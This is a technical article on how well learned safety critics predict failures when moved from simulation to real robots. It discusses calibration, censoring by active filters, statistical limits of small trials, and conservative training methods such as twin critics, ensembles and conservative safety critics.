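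How early an alarm must come depends on what the robot can do about the danger. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 failures of a simulated robot arm. It found only 14 in which the arm, at some moment, had at least an even chance of succeeding by carrying on. Allowing a scripted recovery movement as well raised the number to 34. Most alarms came after the last such moment, but so did about 73% of alarms set off at random times, so lateness alone does not show that a monitor is bad.

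### Why hardware gives a weaker reference

In simulation, an engineer can closely estimate the true score by running the policy many times. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024, *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*) ran a policy for 100 simulated episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the result with the critic's estimate. The critic of a standard algorithm, both trained and tested in simulation, clearly underestimated the cost. If the true risk is 0.3, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of at most 0.046, and using 400 runs instead halves that limit.

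A simulator can also restart from any saved state. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the full state of the simulated arm at regular intervals and ran 128,340 alternative continuations from these saved states. When they replayed 3,000 of them as a check, the joints followed exactly the same path every time.

An engineer can't put a real humanoid into exactly the same stumble 100 times to measure the risk of that state, so they have to pool different states with similar scores, as a reliability curve does. The curve shows whether the critic is right on average at each score, but it can hide errors that cancel. If half the states with a score of 0.2 are harmless and the other half carry a risk of 0.4, the critic looks perfectly calibrated at that score. Separate curves for fast and slow movement, or for dry and wet floors, would reveal some of these errors.

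Successive measurements are also far from independent. Mao and colleagues tested their predictor on 22,253 frames from the real car under four kinds of disturbance, but the frames came from only 37 drives, and those with delayed processing came from five. They split their training and test data by whole drives because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Error bars also need to account for this dependence. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues grouped related tasks instead of treating each episode as independent, one 95% interval widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

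### What an active filter hides

Suppose a filter rejects any action that the critic scores above 0.1, and the critic correctly gives 100 actions a score of 0.2. The recovery policy takes over each time and keeps the robot upright. About 20 of the rejected actions would have led to a fall, but the log shows 100 rejections and no falls, as it would if none or all of the actions had been dangerous. A reliability curve drawn from this log would plot a score of 0.2 against a fall rate of 0, making an accurate critic look too cautious.

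When the filter blocks an action, the outcome of that action is never observed, which statisticians call censoring. This makes false alarms hard to count while the filter is running. Missed violations remain visible, because the robot falls and the log shows a low score beforehand. But an underestimate can still go unnoticed if the filter passes a risky action and then prevents the fall at the next step. Whether the first score was wrong depends on whether it was meant to account for later interventions. In SQRL's implementation, the training targets assume an unfiltered policy, so the scores estimate risk without those interventions.

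Hospitals have the same problem with alerts that predict when a patient will deteriorate. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) shows that judging every time step separately is misleading. If an alert sounds at hour 3 and the patient deteriorates at hour 6, a two-hour window counts the alert as false. It then counts silence at hour 4 as a miss, although staff would have begun treatment at hour 3. A fairer method judges each run by its first alarm. Even then, data recorded without interventions give only an upper limit on how many bad outcomes the alarms could prevent. Schuler and colleagues consider a randomised trial ideal, with alerts active in one group and suppressed in the other.

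Human supervisors also censor outcomes. In the street test in *CostNav* (2025), a delivery robot ran a navigation policy trained in simulation. A safety operator stopped the robot in two of eight runs before the collision was over, so *CostNav* had to estimate how hard the impacts would have been.

### Why a collision rate cannot convict the critic

A robot with a safety filter can crash because the critic scored a dangerous action too low, the engineer set the threshold too high, the recovery policy failed after a timely alarm, or no action could have prevented the crash. The collision rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. Engineers can narrow them down using the scores recorded before each crash. A low score throughout suggests that the critic was wrong, while a high score well before impact suggests that the recovery policy failed.

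In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) trained a critic in the style of *Recovery RL* for a simulated quadcopter and paired it with a recovery procedure that searched for actions the critic scored as low-risk. The quadcopter crashed in 50% of test runs with this system and 52% without it. A weak recovery procedure could have explained the crash rate, but the predicted risk stayed low, which is evidence that the critic was at fault. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the search found actions unlike the training data, to which the critic wrongly gave low scores. They had trained the critic on only 25 failures, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues had used several hundred.

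The response to an alarm can matter as much as the alarm's accuracy. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared two responses to the same alarms: stopping and restarting, and the scripted recovery movement. The recovery movement cut the added cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Common measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but stopping and restarting did not lower the cost relative to ignoring the alarms in any of 15 comparisons. All the failures in this study were time-outs, so we can learn little about falls from these costs. An alarm would probably be worth much more if it prevented a broken arm.

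Comparing runs with the filter on and off shows whether the whole system helps. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a real robot with a lidar-based shield had no collisions in 18 runs. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8% of runs, which corresponds to five in 18. If the shield had no effect, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded group only about 2.3% of the time. This is fair evidence that the shield as a whole helps, but it does not measure whether the shield's risk estimates were calibrated.

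### How much a few trials can show

If a robot collides in 8 of 10 trials, the observed collision rate is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. A run of trials with no violations is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The table gives the highest true violation rate consistent with such a run at 95% confidence, assuming the trials are independent.

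| Trials without a violation | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Small tests can still expose a grossly wrong critic. If it predicts a 5% risk of falling for each of ten runs and the robot falls in five, the prediction is almost certainly too low, since a true 5% risk would produce five or more falls in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. Smaller errors take many more runs to detect. An engineer needs roughly 150 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that a predicted 5% risk is really 10%.

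Only violations count toward the sample for a miss rate, and measuring a miss rate of 20% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 of them. Measuring a false-alarm rate likewise requires enough safe runs. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), each real-robot test had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration. These were too few to certify targets for detection and false alarms together, so the paper analysed its guarantees only on a simulated benchmark.

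### A test that isolates the critic

The cleanest test records the critic's scores but gives them no control over the robot. *λ-Reachability* comes closest to this. Its safety value function was trained in simulation for one fixed policy, then used to score recordings of a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot ran without intervention while the researchers pushed it or threw balls at it. In the balance task, the function scored 0.21% of unsafe states as safe in simulation and 20.31% on the robot. The paper calls these errors false positives because it treats "safe" as the positive result. The laboratory pushes may have differed from the simulated disturbances, so the change in dynamics may not explain the whole increase.

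A stricter test would change only the dynamics and sensors. The engineer trains a critic in simulation for the exact controller that will drive the robot, freezes both, and runs them in simulation and on hardware from matching starting positions with matching disturbances. The errors in simulation show what the critic failed to learn. Any further errors on hardware come from the robot's dynamics and sensors.

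A human driver is a useful substitute when no controller is safe enough, but people behave differently from the policy whose risk the critic learned. If the driver brakes sooner than the policy would, a correct risk score will look too high. The driver may also put the robot into states that never occurred in training.

The test needs violations, so the engineer has to produce them without serious damage. One way is to mark a forbidden area that contains nothing to hit. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this in a second experiment with their surgical arm, replacing the physical obstacles with a virtual stay-out zone, although such a zone cannot test how well a critic predicts contact forces. Another way is to have someone provoke failures. In *SAFER* (2022), an expert operator spent ten minutes trying to crash a robot while its collision avoidance was active. Repeating this exercise with soft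 obstacles and the avoidance switched off would show which crashes the critic predicted. However, failures are more frequent when someone provokes them, so the share of alarms that prove correct will be higher in such a test than in ordinary use.

An engineer can estimate how many alarms are false while the filter is running by having the software ignore a random tenth of the alarms raised where a violation would do no harm. Each ignored alarm then represents ten alarms. If the critic raises 200 such alarms and four of the 20 ignored ones end in a violation, an estimated 20% of the alarms were justified, with a 95% interval from 6% to 44%.

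## How badly do safety critics mispredict on real robots?

*λ-Reachability* provides the most direct measurement. Its safety value function scored 0.21% of unsafe states as safe in simulation and 20.31% on a real humanoid. Most other experiments cover only part of the move from simulation to hardware. Some trained the critic on the same robot used to test it, and others trained and tested it only in simulation.

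The table shows where each study trained and tested. One predictor, from *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is not strictly a safety critic, because it is a network trained to predict whether a robot arm will fail at its task, even if the failure is harmless.

| Study | Robot | Trained on | Tested on | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
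| *λ-Reachability* | Unitree G1 humanoid | Simulation | Real robot | Dynamics, sensors, type of push |
| Liu and colleagues | Kuka arm with a wrench | Simulation | Real robot | Dynamics, sensors, nut size |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | da Vinci surgical arm | Real robot | Same robot | Nothing deliberate |
| Shithil and Liu, USB task | Franka arm | Real robot | Same robot | Cable layout, nearby objects |
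| Shithil and Liu, block and nut tasks | Simulated arm | Simulation | Simulation | Camera angles, object positions |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* | Simulated Unitree Go2 | Simulation | Simulation | Terrain, pushes |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Simulated Minitaur | Simulation | Simulation | Foot friction, walking speed |

### From simulation to a real robot

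Unlike a cost critic, the humanoid's value function estimates the worst value that a safety signal will reach, and any value above zero counts as a violation. In the balance task, the signal depends on the height and tilt of the robot's body. On the real robot, a headlight turned red when the function first predicted a violation.

Scoring 20% of unsafe states as safe could be a mild fault or a serious one, depending on which states the function misses. Suppose a push makes a fall certain under the current policy and the robot hits the ground 50 steps later, so all 50 states before the impact count as unsafe. If the function flags every state from the eleventh onward, it has scored 10 of the 50 as safe, which is 20%, but the warning still comes about 40 steps before the impact. The rate would also be 20% if the function detected four out of five such falls immediately and missed the fifth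 completely. A recovery policy might cope with a warning that comes 10 steps late, but it could do nothing about a fall the function missed.

Liu and colleagues tested a Kuka arm that has to fit a wrench over a nut with only 1 to 2 mm to spare. They recorded 10,000 simulated attempts and trained a small network to predict, from the recent positions of the wrench and nut, whether an attempt would succeed before time ran out. When the predicted chance of success drops too low, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again. They then used the network on the real arm without further training, for 50 trials at each of three nut sizes, only one of which had appeared in training.

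Without forecasting, the arm succeeded in 94%, 92% and 92% of trials at the three sizes. With the network, it succeeded in 100%, 100% and 96%. Total failures fell from 11 in 150 trials to 2 in 150, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

But a much simpler rule did nearly as well. It ignored the positions of the wrench and nut and restarted any attempt that had gone on so long that similar simulated attempts rarely succeeded. The arm failed five times in 150 trials with this rule and twice with the network, a gap that chance alone would produce almost half the time. The network had still learned something in simulation that held on the real arm, and the better evidence for this is that it interrupted fewer good attempts. Among successful trials, it triggered a retry in 8%, 14% and 2% at the three sizes, compared with 14%, 27% and 13% for the simple rule.

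These results do not show how often the network was wrong, because Liu and colleagues report neither missed failures nor false alarms. Even an inaccurate forecaster can raise the success rate here, since a needless retry takes only a little time and damages nothing, but a walking robot that is falling can't stop and try again.

One of their forecasters was never run on the real arm because it took the number of elapsed time steps as an input. The real controller ran at a different frequency from the simulated one, so the same step count meant a different stage of the attempt. More accurate physics in the simulator, such as better models of friction or contact, would not have removed this mismatch.

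### The surgical arm's missed collisions

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic for their surgical arm on 6,000 transitions from the arm itself. The arm had to bring its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The critic's only information about the scene was a 48-by-64-pixel image from an overhead camera. They ran the method three times on the arm.

The recovery policy takes control when the critic scores an action as unsafe, so if it was not in control during a violation, the critic had missed the danger. On the real arm, the critic missed every violation this way. In a simulated task called object extraction, where a gripper lifts one block without toppling others, the critic had raised an alarm and the recovery policy was in control during 95% of violations in its model-free form and 98% in its model-based form.

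Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic was the bottleneck on the real arm. A better recovery policy could not have prevented those collisions, because the system never activated it. They also point out that their method counts late alarms as failures of the recovery policy. Some of the 95% to 98% in object extraction may therefore be cases where the critic raised the alarm too late for any recovery to work.

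In most of the simulated tasks, the critic raised an alarm before most violations, so a robot without a good recovery policy could at least have called a human supervisor. On the real arm, calling a supervisor when the alarm sounded would have prevented none of the recorded collisions, because no alarm was active when they happened.

The critic's errors were large if the collisions were predictable. With γ at 0.55, an action that is certain to cause contact on the next step has a true score of 0.55. The critic gave the actions before the recorded collisions 0.05 or less, which is at least eleven times too low if contact was certain. But a score below 0.05 would be correct for an action with less than a 9% chance of contact. The arm's cables make its movements imprecise, so some collisions may have been unlikely when the critic scored the action. Others may have been false detections by the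 arm's contact detector, which would also have counted as missed violations.

The 0% figure also does not measure how often the critic missed danger, because successful recoveries leave no violation to count. Suppose the arm heads for an obstacle 100 times. The critic raises an alarm 90 times and the recovery policy steers away every time, but the other ten approaches end in a collision. The recovery policy was in control during 0% of the collisions, and that figure would be the same if the critic had caught 99 of the approaches or only 50.

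Object extraction could show the opposite pattern. If the critic catches 99 dangers out of 100 but the blocks topple anyway in 20 of those 99, the recovery policy is in control during 20 of the 21 violations, or 95%. The difference between the arm and the blocks could therefore come partly from how easy each is to rescue. An arm that moves in small increments can stop, while a tilting block may keep falling whatever the gripper does.

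Other simulated tasks suggest that camera images made violations harder for the critic to predict. The recovery policy was in control during 83% to 86% of violations in a maze where the critic received the robot's exact position, compared with 58% to 72% in a maze where the critic received only images. This comparison is rough because the two mazes had different layouts. Pretraining used 20,000 transitions in the image maze, more than three times as many as on the real arm.

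No simulation gap contributed to the arm's missed collisions. A critic trained in simulation could make the same learning errors and would also be affected by mismatched dynamics.

### SEVI under familiar and unfamiliar conditions

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu tried to build a critic that detects when it lacks the data to estimate an action's risk. Their "evidential critic" outputs four numbers (m, ν, α and β) instead of the single risk value an ordinary critic outputs.

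During training, the program converts each target risk y into log-odds, z = log(y/(1 − y)), and treats z as a sample from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are unknown. The output m is the estimate of the mean, and ν measures how much evidence supports it. The outputs α and β describe the variance. From these four numbers, the program calculates the risk and the uncertainty:

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

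uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

The training loss has two terms. The first decreases as the network gives a higher probability to the observed targets. The second is a penalty proportional to |z − m| · (2ν + α), which is large when the network's estimate is wrong but its supposed evidence is high. While the robot runs, the recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold.

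The USB task used thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose the critic outputs m = −2, α = 2 and β = 1 for two actions, but ν is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Both actions have a risk of 0.12, well below the threshold. The robot executes the first because its uncertainty is only 0.1, but the recovery policy replaces the second because its uncertainty is 1.

Shithil and Liu tested this critic on two simulated tasks and one real one. In block plucking, the simulated robot removes the middle block from a stack of three. In the nut task, it carries a square nut to a peg. In the real task, a Franka arm plugs a USB connector into a motherboard, and a violation means entering a forbidden area or pressing too hard. For comparison, they trained an SQRL-style critic, which outputs only a risk, on the same labels.

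Each critic was tested under familiar conditions and then under a shift. The shift moved the cameras and the stack in the block task, changed the positions of the nut and peg in the nut task, and added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables in the USB task. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task and condition | SQRL-style: balanced accuracy | Failures missed | False alarms | SEVI: balanced accuracy | Failures missed | False alarms |
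|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, familiar | 0.85 | 23% | 7% | 0.93 | 8% | 6% |
| Block, shifted | 0.66 | 39% | 29% | 0.80 | 27% | 12% |
| Nut, familiar | 0.52 | 77% | 19% | 0.75 | 34% | 17% |
| Nut, shifted | 0.49 | 62% | 41% | 0.65 | 52% | 17% |
| USB, familiar | 0.70 | 42% | 19% | 0.84 | 18% | 14% |
| USB, shifted | 0.58 | 49% | 35% | 0.74 | 43% | 9% |

None of these critics was trained in simulation and then tested on hardware. The block and nut critics were trained and tested in simulation, while the USB critic was trained on real runs in which a person had marked the moment of failure. The shift in the USB task was also mainly visual. Nobody changed the arm's motors or the connector's friction, so the results provide little evidence about mismatched dynamics.

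In the USB task, the SQRL-style critic missed 42% of failures under familiar conditions and 49% after the shift to new cables, so the shift accounts for only a small part of the miss rate. The shift had a bigger effect on false alarms, which rose from 19% to 35%.

SEVI's change was more worrying, because its missed failures in the USB task rose from 18% to 43% under the shift while its false alarms fell from 14% to 9%. A critic that detected unfamiliar scenes should have predicted failure more often in them. SEVI's balanced accuracy under the shift was still much higher than the SQRL-style critic's, at 0.74 against 0.58, but mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It caught 57% of failures, compared with 51% for the SQRL-style critic.

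Shithil and Liu also tested SEVI without the uncertainty trigger. In the shifted USB task, this version caught 54% of failures and gave false alarms in 36% of safe runs. The full version gave false alarms in only 9% of safe runs, which is hard to explain because, with everything else the same, adding a trigger cannot reduce alarms. The two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their risk thresholds. Shithil and Liu do not describe the difference, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the uncertainty estimate.

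They do have separate evidence that the critic's uncertainty responds to missing data. They trained the critic on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the arm getting stuck between two ports, then tested it on 50 new recordings of the same failure. The more recordings it had trained on, the lower its uncertainty was.

The filters also reduced unsafe events while the arm was learning the USB task. Each method had three three-hour training sessions on the real arm. The arm averaged 56 unsafe events per session without a filter, 35 with the SQRL-style filter, 32 with SEVI without the uncertainty trigger, and 15 with full SEVI. Even a critic that misses nearly half of all failures can therefore prevent many unsafe events, although the arm still averaged almost 12 per hour with the SQRL-style filter.

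### Shifts within the simulator

Simulation-only tests can show how a critic responds when one known condition changes, but they can't measure the gap between simulation and a real robot. The receding-horizon critic learned on flat ground with a simulated Unitree Go2. It predicts whether the robot will stay upright over a fixed number of future steps, and a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. Five networks make the prediction, and the pessimistic ones get more weight.

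Under random pushes, this critic scored 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground. Its average warning time before a failure fell from 30 steps (0.6 seconds) on flat ground to 25 steps (0.5 seconds) on uneven ground. The share of safe episodes it scored as unsafe fell slightly, from 7.4% to 6.1%. Its errors therefore shifted toward underestimating risk on uneven ground.

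The same test included SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls, which scored 16.8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 24.8% on uneven ground. The new critic made fewer of these errors on both surfaces, but despite its pessimistic averaging, its error rate rose by about ten percentage points on uneven ground, compared with about eight for SafeFall.

These percentages may be unreliable because they conflict with the accuracies reported in the same paper. If the critic misjudged 8.0% of unsafe episodes and 7.4% of safe ones on flat ground, its overall accuracy there would be at least 92%, but the paper reports 61.6%. On uneven ground, the error rates imply an accuracy of at least 82%, but the paper reports 58.0%. The increase in missed failures is plausible, since SafeFall also shows one, but the true rates could be quite different.

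In an example from the same paper, a mismatch makes a critic too cautious. A second version of the critic scores states rather than actions, so it needs a model of the robot to predict which state an action will lead to. That model used the simulator's standard physics even when the test conditions differed. During one run on uneven ground, the predicted next states scored as low as about 0.5, where 1 means safe, although the states the robot reached scored close to 1. The filter changed actions that needed no correction. The paper notes that the same kind of error can also hide an imminent failure.

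Srinivasan and colleagues report that their method still worked when they increased the friction under the feet of their simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur. The fall rates in their main results are for the Minitaur experiments in general.

Fall rates can't show whether the critic's scores were still accurate after the change. Suppose extra friction left every score at half the true risk. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter would still block any action with a true risk above 0.2, so the robot would fall less often than without a filter. But the robot would also execute actions with a true risk between 0.1 and 0.2, which the filter should have blocked.

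### The missing calibration curve

None of these experiments produced a calibration curve for a simulation-trained cost critic on a real robot, so we can't tell from them whether a score of 0.1 from such a critic typically means a true risk of 0.12 or 0.5. The humanoid's value function doesn't settle this because it outputs a safety margin rather than a probability. Collision rates, such as those for the humanoid in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, measure the whole filter, not the critic alone.

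Shithil and Liu report calibration on hardware, but their critics were trained on real data. In the USB task, SEVI's expected calibration error was 0.07 under familiar conditions and 0.09 under the shift. A group of five ordinary critics, whose disagreement measures uncertainty, had errors of 0.38 and 0.30. Although SEVI's calibration error was low in both conditions, its missed failures rose from 18% to 43% under the shift. Calibration error doesn't capture the direction of mistakes.

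Liu and colleagues nearly had the data for a calibration curve. Their network was trained in simulation and outputs a probability of success, and they ran the real arm 150 times without letting any forecast affect the runs. Scoring recordings of those runs with the network would show how often attempts failed at each predicted probability. The curve would be rough, though, because only 11 of the 150 attempts failed. If the network had predicted nine of those failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 48% to 98%.

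## Does training the critic to overestimate risk help?

If critics tend to score risk too low on the robot, an obvious remedy is conservative training, which pushes the critic to score risk above its best estimate. Researchers developed most forms of it because critics often underestimate risk even in the simulator they learned from, an error unrelated to hardware.

### Underestimation inside the simulator

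Suppose a robot can choose between two actions that each have a true score of 0.3, and the critic scores each one 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal chance, independently of the other. The lower of the two scores is 0.2 three times out of four and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. For errors e with a mean of zero,

E[min (Q(s, a) + e)] ≤ min Q(s, a)

A filter produces the same selection effect but leaves the critic unchanged, whereas in training the low score becomes part of the next target. The critic's equation uses the score of the next action a′, and a policy that has learned to avoid risk picks an a′ that the critic scores low. The target for the previous step is then too low, and the error spreads backwards through the states. If each later state adds a shortfall of 0.05, the total is 0.05 · (γ + γ² + …), or 0.05γ/(1 − γ). That is 0.45 at a γ of 0.9, 0.12 at 0.7 and 0.06 at the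 surgical arm's γ of 0.55, where the shortfall would exceed the arm's whole risk threshold of 0.05.

Wu and colleagues found this bias in soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard algorithm, when they compared its critic's estimates with averages over 100 simulated episodes. The multiplier is a weight on cost that rises while the estimated cost is above a limit and falls while it is below. Whenever the weight is positive, the policy moves toward actions with low estimated costs, which produces the minimisation bias. The policies also broke their cost limits. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, whereas the algorithm compares a cost estimate with a fixed number. A small error near the limit can therefore move the multiplier in the wrong direction. A safety critic with a risk threshold has the same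 weakness.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same problem in two other algorithms, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method with a more elaborate rule for adjusting the multiplier. For each comparison, they averaged the discounted costs of 1,000 simulated episodes. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments and throughout training. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still treated the bias as an open problem for algorithms that learn from stored data.

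### Twin critics, ensembles and remembered failures

The easiest correction is to train two critics and use the higher score, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did. If the critics' errors are independent in the two-action example, an action's score is too low only when both critics underestimate its risk, which happens a quarter of the time. The lower of the two actions' scores then averages 0.3125, slightly above the true 0.3. But if the critics always make the same errors, the average is 0.25 again.

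Real twin critics fall in between because they learn from the same data. Gao and colleagues tried using the higher of two cost critics' estimates in two simulated navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to the remaining correlation between the networks.

Wu and colleagues go further and train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. They replace the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

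Q_upper = mean of the critics' estimates + k · standard deviation of the estimates

If five critics score an action 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.051. The upper bound, which is the mean plus k standard deviations, is 0.145 with k at 0.5 and 0.222 with k at 2. A filter with a risk threshold of 0.2 would allow the action with k at 0.5 and block it with k at 2.

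In the simulated tasks, a larger k generally lowered costs, although too large a value also lowered rewards. With k at 0, violations were much more common, and in two navigation tasks the policy never settled within its cost limit. In one of those navigation tasks, where costs were rare, the upper bound still did not exceed the true cost early in training. Falls are also rare, so the bound might be too low for a walking robot's critic as well.

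Li and colleagues use a related method in which each critic predicts a distribution of future costs as a set of quantiles. They pool the quantiles from all the critics and discard the lowest before computing a target.

Gao and colleagues instead add an extra cost in places that resemble past failures. Their method stores unsafe states and compares each new state with the ten nearest stored ones. The closer they are, the higher the extra cost. A second rule compares the critic's estimates with the costs of recent runs, then raises the extra cost if the estimates are too low and reduces it if they are too high. The critic's measured error moved close to zero, and the policies exceeded their limits much less often.

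They also replaced the memory with a constant added to the cost, in a task that allowed a total cost of 25 per episode. Adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. They conclude that a larger cost estimate does not necessarily make a policy safer. A likely reason is that a constant raises the cost of every state equally, so it does not steer the policy toward safer ones.

All these corrections aim at the true score in the simulator, so they reduce the critic's learning error but not the error from mismatched dynamics. The ensemble's members disagree less as simulated data accumulate, and Wu and colleagues saw their disagreement shrink toward zero. For a robot with different dynamics, the safety margin would disappear while the dynamics error remained. A memory of simulated failures has a similar gap, because it holds only failures that the simulator can produce.

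### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the overestimate into the critic's loss. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method that underestimates rewards for actions missing from a fixed dataset, and reversed its sign so that the critic overestimates risk. The critic minimises

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

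The first term, weighted by α, lowers the loss when the critic gives higher scores to the actions the current policy would take and lower scores to those in the data. The second term is the usual squared error.

While the robot learns, the program filters actions much as SQRL does, drawing up to 100 candidates and falling back on the lowest-scoring one if none passes. The threshold changes as training proceeds:

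threshold = (1 − γ) · (χ − V̂)

Here χ is the highest acceptable chance of failure per episode, and V̂ is the share of episodes in the last round of training that ended in failure. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.05 and V̂ at 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0004. If V̂ exceeds χ, the threshold becomes negative and a critic with scores between 0 and 1 rejects every action. The program then relies only on the critic's ranking.

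The main theorem limits the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability,

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The term ζ is the sampling error in V̂, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much an action adds to the risk. The parameter δ limits how far the policy can move in one update. The quantity ε_C is the average change in risk from taking the new policy's actions for one step, measured at the state where that change is largest. A larger Δ therefore lowers the upper bound on failures, while a larger policy change raises it.

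At the published settings, with γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term equals 1,400 · ε_C. To guarantee a failure probability below χ, Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume the worst case, an ε_C of 2, and derive that Δ must exceed 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ), plus a small term for sampling error. At their settings that is 28, but risk scores between 0 and 1 can't produce a Δ above 2, so the worst-case guarantee never applies. If the true ε_C were 0.01, a Δ of 0.14 would be enough, apart from the sampling error. The theorem shows how overestimation can offset the risk of a policy update, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained robots' failure probability is below χ.

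The theorem also concerns failures in the environment where the program collects its data, so if that environment is a simulator, the theorem bounds the simulated failure rate.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point agent and a car navigated around traps, a Franka Panda arm pushed a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged Laikago learned to walk. The method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and the robots learned their tasks about as well. Some failures occurred even with χ at 0, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors early in training.

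It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the conservative term. The comparison methods differed in other ways too, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues report no run of their own method without the term (α = 0). They tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and the choice made almost no difference. One possible reason is that the threshold is very low. If few actions pass, the program often picks the action with the lowest score, and raising all the scores together doesn't change which action that is.

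### How much the penalty adds

Another possible reason becomes visible when the critic is a simple table with one entry for each state and action. Take a single state. Let β(a) be the share of the data in which the robot took action a there, and π(a) the probability that the current policy takes it. Let B(a) be the backup, meaning the ordinary target for that action. The loss for this state is

L = α · (Σ β(a)Q(a) − Σ π(a)Q(a)) + ½ · Σ β(a) · (Q(a) − B(a))²

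Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

α · (β(a) − π(a)) + β(a) · (Q(a) − B(a)) = 0

Q(a) = B(a) + α · (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

Suppose the data contain two actions equally often, so β is (0.5, 0.5), while the policy takes the first 90% of the time, so π is (0.9, 0.1). With α at 0.1, the first action's score rises by 0.08 and the second's falls by 0.08. The average score over the policy's actions rises by 0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.064. When π equals β, the penalty is zero for every action, whatever α is.

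This may explain why α mattered so little in the experiments. The policy changed slowly and kept adding its own actions to the data, so π and β may have stayed close together. The theorem's minimum value for α also depends on how much the two differ. Its denominator contains an average of π/β − 1, where β is the previous policy, so the minimum grows without limit as successive policies become alike.

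A conservative critic can therefore give some actions a lower risk score than an ordinary critic would. Suppose a common action and a rare one each carry a 28% chance of an immediate fall and no danger afterwards. At a γ of 0.9, the correct score for each is 0.25, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 should block both. The conservative critic scores the common action 0.33 and the rare one 0.17. The filter rejects the common action, draws again, and within 100 draws almost certainly finds the rare one, which passes. If training continued, the data would soon contain more of the rare action and its score would rise, but a frozen critic on a robot would repeat the mistake.

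### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar physics

The backup B(a) still comes from simulated next states, so the size of the penalty does not depend on the difference between simulated and real dynamics. In the earlier gait example, the simulated score was 0.083 when it should have been 0.310. A single penalty of 0.08 would raise it to 0.163, and a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would still allow the gait.

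But the backup also includes penalties from later steps, which can add up to much more. Suppose the gait offers two equally risky actions at every step, and the data and policy have the same proportions as before. The table shows the simulated score of the action the policy prefers. In the middle column, π and β differ only at the current step.

| α | Policy matches the data | Policy differs at one step | Policy differs at every step |
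|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.143 |
| 0.038 | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.312 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.686 |

With an α of 0.038 and a policy that differs from the data at every step, the critic's score almost exactly matches the true score of 0.310. But an engineer would need to know how often the robot falls to choose that α. If the robot's chance of a fall were 2% per step, the true score would be 0.153, and the same critic would block an acceptable gait. The numbers in the table would not change, because they depend only on the simulator, α and the two sets of action probabilities.

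The braking robot is a worse case. Its policy always brakes fully, and its data consist of full braking, so π and β are identical and the penalty is zero. The conservative critic therefore scores full braking at 0.4 m from the wall as 0, as an ordinary critic does, and the robot crashes on the slippery floor.

The loss also uses only states from the data, so it does not directly raise the risk scores of states that the simulated robot never visited. The network might overestimate risk in those states too, but training includes no check for this.

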